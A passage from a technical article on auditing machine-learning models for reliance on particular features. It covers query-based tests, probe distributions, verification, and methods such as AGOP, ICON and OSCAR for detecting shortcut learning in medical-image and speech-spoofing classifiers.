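where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is the probability of a value below the given one. The result is the same for z₂ and z₃, and it is zero for every other feature. With 10,000 queries, each of these averages has a standard error of about 0.01. The same queries serve for all 10,000 features, and the largest of the irrelevant averages will be about 0.04, so the three relevant features stand out clearly.

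Querying a model at two nearby points shows how its output changes between them. Random samples can't provide this information because they are too far apart. With 10,000 standard Gaussian features, the typical distance between two samples is about 141. *Sample-Efficient Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias* (2024) likewise attributes the advantage of queries in this field to the ability to simulate derivatives efficiently.

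The advantage remains when no function of r directions fits the model exactly. *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that predicts almost as well as the best smooth function of r directions. The algorithm uses queries to estimate gradients of a smoothed version of the output, then keeps the leading eigenvectors of their average outer product. Its running time is a fixed power of p times a factor that depends on r, the accuracy and the function's smoothness, but not on p.

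For algorithms that use only random samples, there is strong evidence that the exponent on p must grow as the required error shrinks, even if the best function is a single rectified linear unit. The number of queries this learner makes grows with p, unlike that of the junta tests, because it has to find the directions and not just count them.

### Choosing the distribution of the probes

Theorists favor Gaussian probes because a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, which suits a test for an unknown subspace. But real data are distributed differently, so a condition that is rare among Gaussian probes may be common among real inputs. Suppose a model uses x₃ only when at least 600 of its 1,000 features are positive. Independent Gaussian features meet this condition about once in seven billion draws, but a large share of real inputs could meet it if their features tend to rise and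 fall together.

A guarantee carries over to the real distribution if no set of inputs is more than K times as probable under that distribution as under the probes. The bound on q is then multiplied by at most K. But K grows very quickly with the number of features. Suppose the real features are also independent Gaussians, but with a variance of 0.9 instead of 1. For 100 features, K is about 200, so a bound of 0.000046 becomes 0.009. For 1,000 features, K is about 10²³, which makes the bound useless.

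Learning theory has a similar problem. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, 2026) gives learning algorithms for input distributions that are smooth relative to the Gaussian. It also proves that, with Gaussian training data and arbitrary test data, statistical query algorithms need resources of order p to a power proportional to 1/ε², even to learn an intersection of two half-spaces. These lower bounds apply to learners that may decline to predict when the test data look unfamiliar, but not to an auditor who can query the model on the test data.

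For one named feature, the auditor can avoid Gaussian probes by starting from real inputs and redrawing only that feature. The certificate then holds for the distribution of real inputs, however complicated, combined with the chosen way of redrawing the feature. (The redrawn inputs may themselves be unrealistic.)

The number of real inputs limits what such a test can show. With 5,000 logged inputs and no changes, the bound is 0.0009. Redrawing the feature twenty times for each input gives 100,000 comparisons but doesn't improve the bound in general, because a condition that none of the 5,000 inputs meets will also be absent from the 100,000 comparisons. The log must also represent future use. As Wu and Hilton point out, a shift in the distribution can make a rare failure much more likely, and a user who wants to cause the failure can search for an input that triggers it.

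The linear-junta test can't use real inputs in this way, because it adds Gaussian noise to every feature at once and its proof relies on Gaussian inputs. Tests for dependence on few features exist even when the yes/no inputs come from an unknown distribution, but De and colleagues see no reason to believe that a distribution-free test for linear juntas is possible.

### What knowledge of the model would add

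Queries reveal the model's output only at the points queried. To extend a result to the points in between, the auditor needs a limit on how the output can vary there.

If a model has a Lipschitz bound L, its output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose L = 10 and an auditor varies x₃ from 7 to 8 in steps of 0.001, holding the other features fixed. Every value of x₃ in this range is within 0.0005 of a query, so the output there differs from the nearest recorded output by at most 0.005. An effect of size 1 confined to the interval from 7.300 to 7.301 would need a slope of at least 2,000, which the bound rules out.

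This covers one setting of the other features. Covering all settings requires a grid over every feature, and even a coarse grid with five values for each of 20 features has about 10¹⁴ points. The bound also has to come from the model's weights or design, because queries can't establish it.

Formal verification uses the weights to prove a property for every input in a region. An example is the two-neuron network whose second layer cancels x₂ when both inputs lie between 0 and 1,

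f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) + max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1).

On that square, the first sum in parentheses is between 1 and 3, and the second is between 0 and 2. Neither is negative, so x₂ cancels everywhere on the square. These two interval calculations cover infinitely many inputs, which no finite number of queries could do.

On a larger square, with both inputs between 0 and 2, the second sum can be negative, so the proof no longer works. Changing x₂ can change the output by as much as 1. Bounding the two neurons separately gives a bound of 4, because it doesn't account for their changes partly cancelling. Splitting the square into the part where the second neuron is active and the part where it is inactive gives the exact answer. But each neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, and 50 such neurons can produce about 10¹⁵.

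An auditor can combine verification with sampling. Suppose the auditor proves that x₃ has no effect anywhere in a region, whatever value it takes, and then finds that 100,000 randomly chosen real inputs all lie in that region. With 99 percent confidence, at most 0.0046 percent of inputs from the same distribution lie outside it. Sampling alone would give the same bound if changing x₃ left the output unchanged in 100,000 trials, but the proof also rules out any hidden condition inside the region under which x₃ matters, including one that a user deliberately searches for. Outside the region, the model could still depend on x₃ in any way.

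## Applying the guarantees to shortcut learning

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is to be used. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define the term by splitting the input into a core feature and a spurious one. In the training data, the spurious feature carries information about the label y that the core feature lacks. In use, it carries none:

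y ⫫ (spurious feature) | (core feature).

A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on the spurious feature.

Suppose half of the chest X-rays in a training set show a disease. Signs in the lungs indicate the correct diagnosis 80 percent of the time. A marking that one scanner prints on its images matches the diagnosis 90 percent of the time, because that scanner is in a ward for seriously ill patients. If their errors are independent, the most accurate classifier always follows the marking, even when the signs in the lungs indicate the opposite, and it is right 90 percent of the time on images like these. In a hospital that uses the scanner for patients of every kind, this classifier's accuracy falls to 50 percent, while a classifier that used only the lungs would still be right 80 percent of the time.

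### Why dependence on a feature is not enough

A guarantee that a model depends on a feature describes only the model, but whether the feature is a shortcut also depends on where people use the model. In a second hospital that reserves the scanner for seriously ill patients, the classifier keeps its 90 percent accuracy, so the marking isn't a shortcut there by this definition, even though the model depends on it exactly as before. A doctor might still object that the classifier only repeats what the staff knew when they chose the scanner, but that objection is about the classifier's purpose.

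*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three other definitions of a shortcut: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature whose correlation with the label isn't causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes can disrupt. The marking in the second hospital is a shortcut by the causal definition but not by the first.

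Their own definition compares two features by how a given model treats pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and agree in the other. They prove that if some feature fully determines the label, every model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100 percent has a shortcut relative to that feature. Asking whether an imperfect model has any shortcut is therefore uninformative under this definition, and an auditor has to specify which shortcut to test for.

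### Auditing a classifier for a scanner marking

The auditor first decides what counts as the feature. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists shortcut cues in medical images and separates printed markers, such as those for portable machines, from the style of a scanner or hospital, which includes borders, resolution and compression. Erasing a marker leaves the style in place, so finding that the model doesn't depend on the marker doesn't rule out that it depends on the scanner's style.

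The auditor can represent each image by the patient's anatomy, whether the marking is present, and where it is. An editing procedure turns any such description into an image, so the marking becomes a single yes/no feature.

Gradients and hidden activations can be used to estimate, with little computation, whether the model depends on the marking. They can also suggest cues the auditor hadn't thought of, but they can miss a dependence.

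An intervention gives stronger evidence. The auditor runs the model on 5,000 real images with and without the marking and counts how often the diagnosis changes. If it changes for 400 of them, the marking affects the diagnosis for an estimated 8 percent of images like these, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.2 to 8.8 percent. If it never changes, the earlier bound applies, and the marking affects at most 0.09 percent of such images, with 99 percent confidence.

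Both results apply only to this editing procedure. *MedQA-MM* points out that editing tools can leave blur or seams that become new cues. The auditor should therefore make the same kind of edit where there is no marking and check that the diagnosis stays the same.

More complex edits are more likely to cause unintended changes. *RoentMod* (2025) uses an image generator to add diseases to chest X-rays. The edits changed diagnostic models' predictions for every disease tested, including diseases the edit had not added. The models may use one disease as a cue for another, but the generator may also have changed more than the intended disease.

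The auditor then compares accuracy in four groups of images, defined by whether the disease and the marking are present. The informative groups are those with only the disease or only the marking, and these are often small. With only 25 images in a group, an accuracy of 60 percent has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Patients in these groups may also be harder to diagnose, for example because their disease is at an early stage. Editing the marking on the same images avoids this problem.

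The marking is a shortcut only if it changes the model's diagnosis and, at the hospital that will use the model, carries no information beyond the anatomy. Checking the second condition requires labelled data from that hospital, because neither the model nor the training data can establish it.

### A marking that moves

A few pixels are enough to describe a marking that always appears in the same corner, but one that can appear anywhere is much harder to describe with a linear subspace. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) imitates hospital tags and treatment devices by adding small squares to chest X-rays and skin images. In one version, the squares are in a different place in each image.

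Suppose the marking is an 8 × 8 pattern in a 224 × 224 image, and the model's score is the best match at any position:

f(x) = max over j of wⱼᵀx,

where wⱼ contains the pattern at position j and zeros elsewhere. There are 217 × 217 = 47,089 positions. Wherever position j gives the best match, the gradient is wⱼ, so if the inputs can take any value, the central subspace contains every wⱼ.

These vectors are linearly independent. In any nontrivial combination of them, one pattern with nonzero weight comes first in reading order. Its first nonzero pixel comes before every nonzero pixel of the later patterns, so they cannot cancel it. The structural dimension is therefore 47,089, or 94 percent of the 50,176 pixels, although the model uses only one fact about the image.

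Even with a perfect estimate of this subspace, the auditor would learn only that the model depends on nearly every pixel. Averaging gradients also hides the marking. Each gradient involves at most 64 pixels, but the average over all positions is nearly uniform except at the edges.

A single layer of a neural network can compute this maximum and pass on one number. The structural dimension in terms of that number is 1. The table compares pixels with three alternatives.

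| Representation | What a guarantee refers to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Fixed patterns of pixels | One moving marking fills most of the space |
| Hidden activations | Changes within one layer | A change within the layer may match no real image |
| Labelled concepts | The labels people gave to the images | It leaves out anything that nobody labelled |
| Nonlinear reduction | All information about the response, in any form | It doesn't show which feature supplies the information |

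The model may still use the marking even if the later layers ignore one direction in the activations, because the marking can also change the activations in other directions. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) decomposes the activations of a trained vision model into concepts and uses gradients to find the spurious ones, without bias labels. Suppressing these concepts substantially raised accuracy in the worst-performing group on two standard image benchmarks. This evidence is empirical, and the method can miss a cue that doesn't appear as a separate concept.

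Nonlinear dimension reduction replaces Bᵀx with arbitrary functions of the input. It aims to recover the central σ-field, roughly the smallest set of yes/no questions about the input whose answers contain all the input's information about the response. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2025), in *Deep Principal Support Vector Machines for Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, learn such functions with a neural network. They prove the method is unbiased, meaning that the functions it targets contain no irrelevant information, and bound its estimation error for a finite sample.

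These proofs are useful for noisy labels but don't help much in an audit. For a noise-free model, the output f(x) is a single number that contains all of the input's information about the output. The auditor already has this reduction but can't tell from it which features the model uses.

### Spurious cues that gradients have exposed

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the average gradient outer product (AGOP) to show which pixels image classifiers rely on. In one test, they trained a network to distinguish trucks from planes after adding a small star to the corner of each image, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star covered at most 56 of 9,216 pixel positions, yet the AGOP showed that the network relied on it alone. In another test, each image was a photograph joined to a handwritten digit, and the network relied mainly on the digit.

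A third classifier, tested without a planted cue, detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79 percent accuracy. The AGOP highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's reduced accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22 points, which confirms that the classifier relies on the eyes. This reliance is not necessarily a shortcut, because people who wear lipstick may often wear eye makeup too, including where the classifier is used.

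Ordinary test accuracy can rise as a network learns a shortcut. In another experiment with stars, a network had nearly perfect training accuracy and about 80 percent test accuracy. With more training, the AGOP shifted toward the star and test accuracy rose to 99.38 percent. This was possible because the star also identified the class in the test images.

Gradients can sometimes reveal that a model relies on a cue, even in images that lack it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a model on images in which a white corner square marks automobiles. The model's accuracy was 98 percent with the square and 63 percent without it. When the square was present, the peak of a saliency map, which shows the gradient at each pixel, fell on that corner in 96 percent of images. The peak of Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over the channels of a late layer, fell there in 100 percent. Without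 the square, the peak still fell on that corner in 56 percent of images for the saliency map and 92 percent for Grad-CAM.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognize sheep by a planted patch. Attribution maps of test images without the patch did not reveal this shortcut. Only tracing the predictions back to influential training images revealed it.

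The best way to combine gradients also varies. In *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), a single map averaged over the whole dataset located the signal best in one kind of synthetic image, but in another kind it did much worse than separate maps for each image. All these maps are empirical indications with no stated error rate. They can miss cues whose position varies and cues to which the model's response is stepped or saturated.

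### ICON: dividing a layer's variance among concepts

A common way to look for a concept in a network's activations is a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the later layers may ignore it. The concept may also be predictable only because it correlates with something else in the activations. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, instead measure how much of a layer's variance each concept explains when all the listed concepts compete:

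1. Record the layer's activations on images with labels for each concept and for the outcome, such as the diagnosis.
2. Find the combination of concepts and the combination of activations with the largest covariance. Remove what they explain and repeat.
3. Divide the variance that each pair explains among the concepts, starting with the one with the largest weight. Each later concept receives only what it adds.
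4. Report the remaining variance as unexplained.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on 90 networks trained on simulated images. Only 15 of the 100 candidate concepts could affect the activations. In the last two hidden layers, ICON assigned 34 and 22 percent of the total importance to the wrong concepts, compared with 52 and 39 percent for the best of seven alternatives. For the network's final score, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better, assigning 14 percent to the wrong concepts compared with ICON's 15 percent.

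ICON was also tested on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs, by pasting a microscope lens into 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma images and training a network on each version. The lens's share of the total importance that ICON assigned to the listed concepts at the output rose from about 0 to 43 percent. The accuracy that the networks owed to the lens rose only to 7 percentage points, so the share doesn't measure how many decisions depend on the lens. For a network that had never seen the lens in training, ICON assigned the lens a share of less than 1 percent, even when the lens and melanoma had a correlation of 0.94 in the audit data. A linear probe assigned the lens up to 12 percent.

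Assigning shared variance to the strongest concept reduces false alarms, but it can hide real dependencies. If a shortcut almost duplicates the diagnosis in the audit data, the variance they share could be assigned to the diagnosis. The skin experiment doesn't test this, because in the images Rane and colleagues used to audit the networks that had learned the lens, the correlation between the lens and melanoma was only 0.30.

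A network identified binge drinkers from brain scans in UK Biobank, a large health study, with 60.0 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. Retraining on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated lowered accuracy to 53.3 percent. This drop supports ICON's finding but doesn't prove it, because retraining produces a different network.

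A second network predicted age from brain scans. ICON attributed 77 percent of the variance in the network's predictions to age and less than 1 percent to the other listed concepts. Another 22 percent remained unexplained, which could reflect unlisted concepts or ones that the network encodes nonlinearly.

ICON has no significance test, so Rane and colleagues applied Shah and Peters's generalized covariance measure to eight concepts. It was significant for scan date, reaction time and alcohol use, the three concepts ICON had ranked highest after age. These dependences were very small, as none of the three concepts explained more than 0.4 percent of the variance.

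### OSCAR: comparing maps from three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for auditing a network's reliance on one suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, without specifying where in the image it appears. OSCAR compares the audited network with one trained for the same task on data balanced by the attribute and another trained to predict the attribute.

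1. For each network and test image, make a heat map of the pixels that contributed to the prediction.
2. Divide the images into regions, rank the regions by average heat, and take each region's median rank over all images.
3. Use linear regression to remove what the balanced network's ranks explain from the ranks of the other two networks, then correlate the remainders.

A high partial correlation means that the audited network and the attribute network emphasize the same regions beyond what the balanced network would explain.

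The first two tests of the method used photographs of faces (CelebA), with hair color as the label and gender as the attribute, and chest X-rays (CheXpert), with fluid around the lungs as the label and sex as the attribute. Only 50 of the 10,000 training images in each set broke the association between label and attribute. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces and 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays. The partial correlation was 0.89 for brain scans (ADNI), with Alzheimer's disease as the label and sex as the attribute. When 40 percent of the training images broke the association, the partial correlation became negative for faces and fell to about zero for X-rays.

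The study also shows why a probe is a poor test of reliance. A probe predicted gender from a face network's activations almost as well when the network had balanced training (0.972) as when it was trained on the skewed data (0.982), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the network trained on the skewed data was much less accurate in its worst group.

OSCAR tests significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times to see how often chance alone gives such a high correlation. It also resamples the test images to obtain confidence intervals. Shuffling treats regions as interchangeable, but neighboring regions usually have similar heat-map values. For one of the networks, ResNet50, the heat maps start from a 7 × 7 grid, so dividing an image into 196 blocks doesn't produce 196 independent values. The p-values are therefore probably too small. A significant result also shows only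 that two sets of maps agree, not that changing the attribute would change the output.

Achara and colleagues also used OSCAR's maps to reweight regions inside the networks. For faces, this raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 21 to 75 percent, while maps whose values had been rearranged left it at 21 percent on average. For X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 26 to 30 percent in one network and fell from 35 to 33 percent in another.

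The method assumes that all images are roughly aligned, so it can miss a marking whose position varies between images. It can also miss a shortcut that the balanced network also uses, because the regression removes it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses the alignment problem by computing maps for each image and sorting them into recurring patterns. It reports several patterns within single datasets, with different error rates. A marking that rarely appears twice in the same place might still not form a pattern.

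### Changing the cue directly

An intervention is easiest to interpret when the correct answer provably stays the same. Tanaka and colleagues study models that predict which of two optimization algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they are minimizing, so stretching those values without changing their order doesn't affect the algorithms, but it does change many of the models' input features.

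A model using all the features explained 85 percent of the variance in the algorithms' relative performance on the original problems, but 23 percent after stretching. A model using only features that stretching doesn't affect explained 45 percent in both cases. The drop shows that the first model relied on information irrelevant to the task. The second model could still rely on a shortcut, because the test can't detect one that stretching leaves unchanged.

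Such a proof isn't possible for speech recordings. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) audited detectors of fake speech in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. In a standard dataset, the silence around the speech differs so much between real and fake recordings that it is almost enough to identify some fakes. The researchers added four seconds of silence to the start of the fakes and measured the detection cost, which combines both kinds of error. It rose from 0.004 to about 0.26 for one detector, and from 0.203 to 0.30 for another whose training had included trimming silence.

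The first detector's cost increased about 65-fold, and the second's increased by half. The first clearly relied on silence, but it still performed far better than the second on the original recordings and no worse on the altered ones.

Other edits were ambiguous. Removing frequencies below 2 kHz from all recordings raised both detectors' costs many times over, but those frequencies also contain genuine traces of speech synthesis. Telephone compression raised both costs by similar proportions, and Rubio and colleagues attribute this increase to a change in recording conditions rather than a shortcut.

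They report the sizes of effects but no significance tests, and they chose their edits after measuring eleven acoustic properties, so they could have missed a cue outside those eleven. They also found that more training data did not remove the reliance on silence. When a detector was also trained on a second dataset, its detection cost still rose about 20-fold, because silence distinguished real from fake speech in the new recordings too.
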